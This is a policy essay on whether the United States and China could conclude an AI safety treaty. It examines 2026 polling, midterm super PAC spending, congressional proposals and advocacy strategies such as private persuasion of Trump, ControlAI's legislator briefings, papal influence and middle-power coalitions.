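Trump and Xi could announce everything they agreed on AI in 2026 without Senate approval. A treaty would need 67 votes if every senator voted, and therefore support from both parties. Most Americans polled in 2026 wanted AI development to slow down, and many favoured working with China on its risks. But there was still no Senate majority for a treaty, and most AI-related campaign money that year was spent on a dispute over domestic rules.

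### What Americans tell pollsters

Most people do not trust the executives who issue the warnings. In July 2023, two months after the extinction statement, 82 percent of respondents in a poll for the AI Policy Institute did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The institute favours cautious development, so it has an interest in such results. In December 2025, the progressive campaign group Demand Progress found that only 8 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety" (Common Dreams, *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 2025). Elbalad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 74 percent of respondents in a later Quinnipiac University poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

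People can distrust executives and still believe their warnings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent worried that future AI systems might threaten human survival. Poll results also depend on how questions are worded. When Fox News asked voters to choose who should oversee AI, 28 percent picked the technology industry, slightly more than picked state governments or Congress (*Voters say go slow on AI development*).

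Americans are more supportive of slowing AI than of banning it. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that in January 2025 far more people preferred a ban on more powerful AI than preferred no regulation. That question offered no middle option, but when the same poll offered compulsory safety measures and government approval before release, 73 percent supported them. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, also found that a majority preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no restrictions on companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47 percent wanted to slow the development of powerful AI while its safety was assessed, and 30 percent wanted to pause it.

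Campaigners for an international ban can cite more favourable figures. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a paper for ControlAI, reports that in British and American polls in 2023, 78 percent supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI and 74 percent wanted policy to stop AI "reaching superhuman capabilities". The paper does not say which country each figure describes.

余's *民意反差：八成美國人贊成美中AI安全合作* reports that 85 percent of respondents to a September 2026 poll preferred cooperating with China to reduce AI risks over winning the AI race as quickly as possible. The poll was for ReThink Media and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that former senator Sam Nunn co-founded. About three quarters of Republicans supported cooperation. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people in a CBS News poll that same week thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.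 The first poll made people choose between cooperation and speed, but many of them may want both.

A treaty would also have to overcome public distrust of the Chinese government. The America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that 74 percent of Americans, including 66 percent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. After respondents considered that China might lead the world in AI, the share who wanted the fastest possible American development rose, but only to a third. Opponents of a treaty would surely argue both that China would not comply and that it might take the lead. Voters may also support limits that need no treaty. In the 2024 poll that TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes, half wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI,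 which China might see as coercion.

| Sponsor | Date | Sample | Question, in summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 people | Do you trust technology executives to regulate AI? | 82% do not |
| AI Policy Institute | Late June 2024 | 1,040 people | Use the US lead to stop any country building powerful AI, or race to outpace China? | 50% stop, 23% race |
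| AI Policy Institute | 19–21 January 2025 | 1,228 people | Ban more powerful AI, or have no regulation? | 48% ban, 18% no regulation |
| Demand Progress | Published December 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | Do you trust companies to put enough weight on safety? | 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans do |
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
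| Nuclear Threat Initiative and ReThink Media | 10–14 September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Work with China to reduce AI risks, or win the race as soon as possible? | 85% work with China |
| CBS News | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Several questions on pace and competition | Most would slow AI but not stop it, and stay ahead of China |

### How much AI counted at the ballot box

In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 midterms, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Two thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good. But the first question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, and voters could support these restrictions without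 having thought about superintelligence.

Other issues probably mattered more. Days before the election, HR NEWS (2026) noted in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. The Straits Times' *US midterms* attributes the Republican defeat largely to living costs and the war in Iran, and notes that the president's party usually loses seats.

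Concern about AI may also have decided few votes because worried voters had no obvious party to reward. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But few thought either party handled AI better. About three quarters of Democrats thought development was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, whose senators would have to supply the last votes for a treaty.

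### Does it matter who gives the warning?

This evidence does not show whether a famous advocate increases support for a treaty. Researchers could test this by showing randomly chosen groups the same proposal, attributed to an executive, a scientist or a politician. None of the poll results above makes that comparison. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments varied what people read about AI, but did not test whether support for a treaty proposal depends on who makes it.

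Low trust in executives might make their endorsement worthless or even harmful. But people may find a warning more convincing when it could cost the speaker money, and Republicans might respond differently to an executive whom Trump had just accused of spreading a hoax.

### Fellowships and lobbyists

Donors worried about existential risk have paid for policy staff in Washington. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, which had also funded RAND's work on AI, was paying the salaries of AI fellows through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. The fellows worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments and for congressional committees. Horizon denied promoting any particular policy. That December, *Politico* reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for a separate group of congressional AI fellows. Kingdon's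 research suggests that such staff can influence which options legislators consider, but a fellow's presence in an office does not prove that the fellow changed its policy.

By May 2024, *Politico* was describing a rival campaign loosely led by IBM and Meta. Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch also took part. Its lobbyists presented AI more as a business opportunity than an existential danger, and said strict safety rules would help China catch up. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had once called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chairman of the House AI Task Force, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. The lobbying may have persuaded him, but he has a graduate degree in AI and could have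 reached that view on his own.

Companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's total rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent $24.4 million in 2024. Companies list the subjects they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each, so these totals don't show how much went toward AI safety or diplomacy.

Executives also had access to legislators at little cost through Senator Schumer's private forums in 2023. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that these forums contributed to the failure of several AI bills because the press and public never heard the case for acting. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg had objected to the private format from the start, and they cannot show that public hearings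 would have saved the bills. But private meetings do little to help voters understand why their senators should support a new law or treaty.

### The midterm spending

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, backed opposing AI policies in 2026. Leading the Future, whose main donors were Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wanted light federal rules in place of differing state laws. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Public First, which had links to Anthropic, supported stricter rules. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by late September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*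 (2026).

Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Public First Action was barred from using Anthropic's first $20 million donation to influence federal elections, a condition the company had set. Much of the early coverage had assumed that Anthropic was paying for election advertisements. The gift may still have helped Public First's candidates indirectly, by attracting other donors and making politicians think that the group could match Leading the Future.

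The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future.

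| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost. In South Carolina, Leading the Future and a closely linked committee supported the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost her seat in a state Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the spending at $4.8 million, while NDTV Profit gives more than $4.1 million. Public First's winners include Scott Wiener, who wrote the California safety bill that Governor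 Newsom vetoed in 2024, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Both will enter the House.

Elon Musk, who had asked the governors for an AI regulator in 2017, was the election's largest donor. He spent over $445 million, nearly four times as much as the two networks combined. The largest share, $205 million according to The Straits Times, went towards Ken Paxton's failed Senate campaign in Texas, an ordinary contest between the parties.

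None of this spending is good evidence of support for a treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) explains that the networks disagreed about whether only Washington should regulate AI or states could pass stricter laws. Their advertisements often did not mention AI. One quoted Trump's promise that the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy "will never let you down", which did not indicate her views on AI or China. Many of the candidates were running for the House, which does not vote on treaties.

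Donors could not count on the politicians they helped, even on domestic rules. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the winning candidate for governor of Florida. Donalds then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

### What Congress did

On 23 September, the day before the Washington summit, 17 senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on standards for frontier AI. Their request, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, calls for oversight of models, human control over autonomous systems and technical verification of any agreement. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

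The senators wrote that they were responding to reports of planned talks, so their letter cannot have put AI on the summit's agenda. They gave safety incidents as a reason for acting, so the letter is not clear evidence of the executives' influence. All 17 signatories were Democrats, and together they had about a quarter of the votes a treaty would need.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further that day. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several AI company employees endorsed the bill, but that it has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill also calls for international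 cooperation, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026), but an American law could not stop a laboratory in China from developing superintelligence.

Senators who want strict AI rules at home do not necessarily trust an agreement with Beijing. Richard Blumenthal, who proposed licensing AI developers in 2023, told Semafor's *Debatable* after the May summit that he would be "very wary" of talks, partly because he feared China would steal intellectual property. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the talks and hoped for "some kind of international agreement".

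Other congressional action treated AI mainly as a contest. *US Senate resolution names China top threat* reports that a bipartisan resolution in May urged the United States to "dominate" the field. At a hearing in June, members of both parties argued for stronger safeguards, saying the country might otherwise lose its lead, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). This argument can win Republican votes for safety rules, but it gives senators no reason to accept limits that would also bind American companies.

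The midterms gave Democrats a 56–44 majority in the new Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If all of them supported a treaty and every senator voted, they would still need 11 Republicans to approve it. Most legislation requires 60 votes in practice, so they would need four Republicans to pass a bill, and Trump could veto it.

In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill she had drafted with Obernolte. Her new version would expand safety-incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, but Obernolte had not agreed to it. Better reporting could also help the incident channel with Beijing.

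Export controls had broader support than any agreement with China. In 2025 the Senate voted to make companies offer AI chips to American buyers before selling them to countries of concern. Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025) reports that Nvidia opposed this provision and that the House bill had no equivalent. Negotiators left it out of the final defence bill. A year later, a scandal over Nvidia's links to a company suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips revived the effort. Leaders of both parties in the House wanted chip restrictions in the next defence bill, which was still unfinished on 1 December. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would make it harder to offer such sales in return for limits on AI.

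## The case for and against relying on a few influential people

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a small Italian non-profit named after the American proposal of 1946, wants the United States and China to lead a binding global treaty before anyone builds superintelligence. Xi has called for global governance of AI since 2023, so the coalition sees Trump as the bottleneck. It has focused almost entirely on winning over a handful of people who can influence him, rather than millions of voters or hundreds of legislators.

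### A plan to persuade Trump

Under the plan, three or four people whom Trump respects would agree to approach him together and persuade him in private to propose a treaty. Xi would accept, and the two governments would conclude the treaty and bring in other countries.

The coalition's list of targets has changed over time and has included Vice President JD Vance, Steve Bannon, David Sacks, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, the investor Peter Thiel and Pope Leo XIV. A 356-page memo profiles each person's interests, philosophy and predictions about AI, and suggests arguments that might appeal to them. To persuade Trump, the coalition recommends the slogan "peace through strength" and the prospect of a signature achievement. It also hopes to use the fact that Trump was born on the day Baruch presented his plan to the United Nations.

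The only source for the coalition's spending and achievements is its own fundraising page. The coalition reports receiving $70,000 and about 2,000 hours of unpaid work, though the $70,000 seems to omit a later grant of $45,000 mentioned in an update. It has one full-time employee and spends about $7,500 a month. In its latest appeal, it asked for $30,000 to cover the next 90 days and about $800,000 for the following 18 months.

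The coalition reports that a tour of the United States in October 2025 produced more than 85 contacts, compared with the 15 to 20 it had expected. They included 23 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It now claims "working channels" to four of the 12 people it considers powerful enough to matter. But talking to an OpenAI employee is still far from persuading Altman to make a request to Trump. The coalition had hoped for five to eight substantive meetings with the targets themselves during 2026, and its latest update mentions none.

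It had also planned a joint private appeal to Trump before his spring summit with Xi. Instead it published an open letter to him on 12 May, the day before his visit to China began. In September it held a roundtable in Washington, which it then turned into private consultations about what a treaty should contain. Nothing Trump and Xi announced in 2026 resembles the treaty it wants.

### The odds of a four-step plan

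Such a plan is fragile because every step must succeed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that enough of Trump's circle agree to help, a 0.4 chance that they then persuade him, a 0.5 chance that Xi then accepts, and a 0.3 chance that the two governments then conclude a treaty. The chance of all four is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.018, or under 2 percent. Even if each chance were 0.6, making every step more likely than not to succeed, the chance of a treaty would be only about 13 percent.

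This multiplication is correct only if each figure is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones have. Xi may be very unlikely to sign an AI treaty next year but fairly likely to sign one that Trump has proposed. Using the lower figure for Xi double-counts the difficulty of persuading Trump.

A shared cause can also make several steps succeed together. Suppose a serious AI incident has a 20 percent chance of happening and would make everyone easier to persuade. The figures in the table are again invented, but their averages match those in the first example.

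| Step | With an incident (20% likely) | Without one (80% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's circle agrees | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Trump agrees | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Xi agrees | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The governments conclude a treaty | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| All four | 0.353 | 0.005 | 0.074 |

The overall chance is now 7.4 percent, four times as high as before. If Trump's circle has agreed, the chance that an incident has happened rises from 20 to 47 percent, which raises the chance of persuading Trump from 40 to 53 percent. A crisis over Taiwan could instead make every step harder at once.

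Nearly all of the 7.4 percent comes from the cases with an incident. Such a campaign should therefore have a draft and contacts ready for when one happens. It would then struggle to show it had made a difference, because the incident alone might have persuaded Trump. The Center for American Progress saw a possible opening of this kind in September 2026, when it argued that recent incidents had made talks with China urgent, though it did not expect a treaty.

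Estimates like these also depend on how many steps the plan is divided into. Ten steps with an 80 percent chance each give an overall chance of only 11 percent. ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, ran into this problem when it estimated its own prospects. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, puts the group's chance of success at about 10 percent with $50 million a year and about 30 percent with $500 million. When commenters on the post, then called *USD50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, asked for the reasoning, one of the three replied that he had begun by assigning a conditional probability to each barrier. He worried that he could push the result down indefinitely by adding barriers, so he went with his gut feeling.

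### Why a few people might be enough

Only the president can open treaty negotiations, so the 17 senators who wrote to Trump in September could only ask him to. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would require a new AI department to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements, but Trump could veto the bill or pursue the agreements half-heartedly. Access to a president does not guarantee success, as Niels Bohr discovered, but Norman Cousins found that it can help when the president already wants an agreement.

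Advocates may also have little time. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and those who expect superintelligence before then have no other president to persuade. Those who expect it later have less reason to rely on him alone.

The approach is also cheap. The coalition puts the cost of its 2025 tour at about $180 per important meeting, while the two AI super PAC networks spent at least $117 million on the midterms. If ControlAI spent $50 million a year for three years and had a 10 percent chance of success, each percentage point of that chance would cost $15 million. At that price, the $800,000 the coalition wants would be worth spending if it raised the chance of a good treaty by about 0.05 percentage points.

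Nobody can measure a difference that small, though, and the calculation assumes a failed attempt does no harm. One reader of the ControlAI post objected that "worth a shot" is a good argument only for efforts that are unlikely to go badly wrong. A clumsy appeal could convince Trump that superintelligence is a weapon he needs before China gets it. Meetings are also only a small part of the work a treaty requires. Someone would still have to draft it, design the verification and win over the Senate.

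### Objections and replies

Influential supporters can change their minds. Musk asked for an AI regulator but later reportedly helped to block modest rules, and Altman requested licences but later called prior approval "disastrous". The coalition can reply that it needs only a few of its 12 targets. If each had a 16 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the coalition would have about a 30 percent chance of winning over at least three and an 11 percent chance of winning over at least four. But the targets' decisions are not independent, because several owe their influence to Trump's favour and might all drop the idea if he turned against it.

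Many of the likely champions also have commercial interests. An executive might support a treaty whose threshold restricts his competitors but not his own company, which would be international regulatory capture. But executives know what their systems can do, and a president could hardly negotiate limits on AI without consulting the companies that would have to obey them. Their support is more persuasive when the proposal would disadvantage their own companies and people with no stake in the industry have written its terms.

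A quarrel or scandal can suddenly end a champion's access to government. J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his security clearance and his role as a government adviser in 1954 after officials questioned his loyalty. Musk fell out with Trump within a week of leaving government. In May 2026 Gulf News' *Pope urges ‘disarming’ of artificial intelligence in major manifesto* described Anthropic as being in a legal battle with the US military. But access can return. Amodei spoke to Trump in France the following month and signed the White House accord in September. A campaign can protect itself by making sure officials and legislators also know its proposal, though that takes much more work than persuading a few people.

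Opponents of a treaty have influential supporters too, and some of them are on the coalition's own list. *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (Love, 2026) reports that Thiel claimed in lectures near the Vatican that people who propose AI regulation are the Antichrist. Opponents also have the easier task, because they only need to persuade Trump to do nothing, but they will lobby him whether or not advocates do. In Britain, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters in about a year, and roughly one with ControlAI, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* If advocates gave up on private persuasion, leaders would hear even less of their case, which is a good reason to seek meetings but not to rely on them alone.

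A partisan messenger may make the issue partisan. The Conservative Environment Network, a British group, spent many years building a caucus of more than 130 Conservative MPs, which shrank to 49 after the party lost the 2024 election. The best counterargument is that legislators trust people from their own side, as when Kissinger and Shultz helped win Republican votes for New START. Bannon might reassure Republicans whom Senator Bernie Sanders would alarm. But a treaty would also need Democratic votes, and some Democrats may be less willing to support it if the coalition succeeds in presenting it as Trump's personal triumph.

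Another objection is that the approach is undemocratic, because the coalition wants a few unelected people to make a private appeal, adapted to one man's character, about a question that affects everyone. Pope Leo XIV has made a related complaint about AI itself, that making it more moral is not enough if a few people decide what is moral. The coalition could answer that voters elected Trump, that lobbying is legal, and that its opponents do the same thing. This answer is most convincing if the result is a published treaty that the Senate votes on, and less convincing if the result is a secret understanding or if the champions settle the terms before anyone else sees them.

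Finally, a leader's promise may not outlast the leader. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety after the Geneva meeting under Biden. The freeze ended only when, according to China's foreign ministry, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. A ratified treaty would be harder to abandon, but George W. Bush still took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Some informal arrangements do last. The hotline between Washington and Moscow has survived every president since Kennedy because both governments find it useful and have staff who operate it. An influential person who secures a leader's promise therefore still needs officials to turn it into routine work.

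### Briefing legislators one by one

ControlAI rejects relying on exceptional individuals. Miotti and colleagues describe much past work on AI risk as "artisanal", because nobody can easily repeat a successful book or a feat of networking. They also argue that governments will ignore or even purge a small faction that demands costly action. They want legislators, journalists, voters and officials to warn a government at the same time.

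The organisation therefore works like a sales team. Its staff write to lawmakers they do not know, meet them, explain the risk of extinction and ask them to sign a statement. They then ask supporters to speak publicly or propose legislation. Managers can count the results of each step, and the work does not require rare talent. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months, and parliamentary hearings on AI risk followed.

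In Britain, ControlAI started in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and about three people doing the work. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed its statement, and nearly half of those who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. lgonza calls this one of the fastest campaigns of its kind in recent British history. lgonza and a co-writer acknowledge a conflict of interest, since they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and took most of their figures on the campaign from ControlAI.

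The achievement is less impressive on closer inspection. Thirty-two of the signatories sit in devolved legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost evenly between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, so fewer than 50 of the 650 MPs have signed. The signatories describe superintelligence as a danger to national and global security, but they ask only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is much less than an international ban.

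The briefings have at least led some legislators to act. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. He later introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, that would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek a global ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

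Even this method needs champions. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, describes Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, as leading the effort in London. But unlike a campaign that relies on a few influential people, ControlAI can lose one supporter and still have many others.

The organisation has done less in the United States, where most of the support for a treaty would have to come from. By March 2026 it had briefed staff in more than 90 congressional offices, according to the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026). It had also met 18 members of Congress personally. With $50 million a year, it expects to hire about 18 people to brief Congress and thinks they could meet every member within three to six months.

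One critic of the ControlAI post thinks warning powerful people makes the danger worse. In this view, AI gives power to whoever controls it, so leaders who learn how dangerous it is will want it more. Musk's early fears, for example, led him to help found OpenAI. ControlAI replies that entrepreneurs and researchers responded by doing what they already did for a living, whereas many people share decisions in a democracy, which should favour caution. Leaders also gain no advantage over anyone if they lose control of AI.

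The critic answers that politicians also compete for power, and will want AI for military and social control. The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides. Einstein's warning helped start a bomb programme, but later warnings helped leaders accept limits. A politician's conclusion probably depends on whether the briefing presents superintelligence as a weapon or as something nobody could control.

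### Mass campaigns

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, several of which relied on large numbers of voters. The table shows four of them.

| Campaign | Main method | Reported support | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Private briefings | 125 lawmakers, 93 of them in Westminster | 16 months |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | Pressure from constituents | 246 lawmakers | About 5.5 years |
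| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | Public pressure and local referendums | 87 MPs | About 12 months |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | Mass letter-writing and a coalition of organisations | 412 MPs | 3.5 years |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Door-knocking | 223,737 pledges from voters | About 12 months |

The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth began in 2005, was the clearest success. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 64 percent of MPs signed a motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Signing a motion is easier than endorsing ControlAI's statement, and most people already accepted that climate change was real. But the demand was new, since no country had a binding national climate law. Letters from constituents gave MPs a reason to act that a private briefing does not, because the writers could vote against them.

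Public support does not always reach politicians in a useful form. Greenpeace volunteers knocked on 50,000 doors, but the campaign produced only 10,315 emails to election candidates. ControlAI's supporters have sent more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers, but lgonza estimates that emails in Britain won only five to ten signatures for the group's statement.

American anger over data centres is largely about local costs, not extinction, as Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* points out. ControlAI avoids campaigning on such issues because it fears that general dislike of AI would lead to weak policies that don't prevent superintelligence. This keeps its demand clear but loses it many possible allies.

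A mass movement would have some legislation to support. The day after the midterms, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, said her party should put a pause on AI development and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause in the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill would cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Sanders plans to revive his bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

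Some people who want a treaty would not go as far as a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, called in September for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. Roll Call reports that he praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach than their ban. A movement that included both positions would be larger but would have to make a vaguer demand.

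### Expertise among officials

A campaign can also help governments understand AI well enough to negotiate about it. In 2023, the Carnegie Endowment hoped that the British and American AI safety institutes would be the first in a global network, and that Yoshua Bengio's scientific panel would lead to a permanent international body. The American institute has at least survived under a new name.

Officials have one of the best records in American AI diplomacy because they negotiated the 2024 pledge on nuclear launches. A treaty limiting AI development would require much more technical knowledge, because someone would have to decide what inspectors should look for. MacCarthy and Schonander want both countries to send technical experts to their talks alongside senior officials.

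Yet they want those talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, not become an arms-control negotiation. Experts who understand AI do not necessarily support a treaty, and those who do still need a president willing to propose one. Building expertise makes an agreement more workable but does little to create the opportunity for one.

### Pope Leo XIV

The Pope has an unusual combination of advantages as an advocate. He is American, leads 1.4 billion Catholics, and has no AI to sell. Days after his election in 2025, he called AI the biggest challenge facing humanity, according to PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*. On 25 May 2026 he published *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical, or major papal letter, to deal extensively with AI. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped present it at the Vatican.

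Leo said there that AI needed to be "disarmed", a word he chose to recall the Church's work for nuclear disarmament. By this he meant ending the race for ever more powerful systems and freeing the technology from monopolies, as well as banning particular weapons. For military AI, he said that people must remain accountable for what a system does, force must stay under effective and responsible human control, and countries must create a shared framework to restrain the arms race. Love, who advises the Vatican's mission to the United Nations, thinks the Church can speak frankly because it has no commercial interest in the technology. Some people in Silicon Valley replied that the Church was not competent to discuss AI.

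The encyclical contains principles that could support a treaty, but not the thresholds or inspection rules that a draft treaty would include. Leo also has a difficult relationship with the government he would have to persuade. Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) reports that he had clashed with the White House over the war with Iran and over the White House's use of religion to justify conflict. Vance, another of the coalition's targets, had cited St Augustine to defend the American attacks. Leo, a scholar of Augustine, disagreed.

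Popes have occasionally helped to produce treaties. John Paul II's mediation between Argentina and Chile led to a 1984 treaty that settled their dispute over the Beagle Channel, but both countries were largely Catholic and had asked for his help. The Vatican has had no formal diplomatic relations with Beijing since the early 1950s. It has long campaigned against nuclear weapons, but Love notes that none of the nuclear-armed states is negotiating disarmament. Leo is more likely to affect AI policy by influencing what Catholic voters and legislators consider acceptable than by persuading Trump.

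### Coalitions of middle powers

Countries such as Canada, Germany and the Netherlands could act before the superpowers do. Amadori, a co-author of ControlAI's funding proposal, recommends that middle powers form their own binding agreement to prevent superintelligence. In the discussion of the funding proposal, ControlAI argues that even two or three highly motivated countries could do a great deal to bring about an international ban. It plans to focus on the G7 countries because it considers them the most powerful ones it can influence democratically.

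Ireland set a precedent in nuclear diplomacy. It had no nuclear weapons, and in 1958 it began pressing the United Nations to stop their spread. The General Assembly unanimously adopted Ireland's resolution in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. But the United States and the Soviet Union had come to want that treaty, and it let them keep their weapons. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would restrict the two leading AI powers more than anyone else.

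Middle powers have some leverage through ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and its German supplier. Refusing to sell their equipment would slow the expansion of computing power everywhere, but it would also hurt Dutch and German companies and invite retaliation from both superpowers. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he would probably see a refusal to sell as one.

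Many governments also have other priorities. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the United Nations received more than 1,500 written submissions before its 2026 AI dialogue, and governments were the only group to rank building their own AI capacity first. Most other groups ranked safety first. A coalition against superintelligence would therefore probably have to offer its members something they want more, such as access to computing power and existing models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised help with civilian nuclear energy to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.
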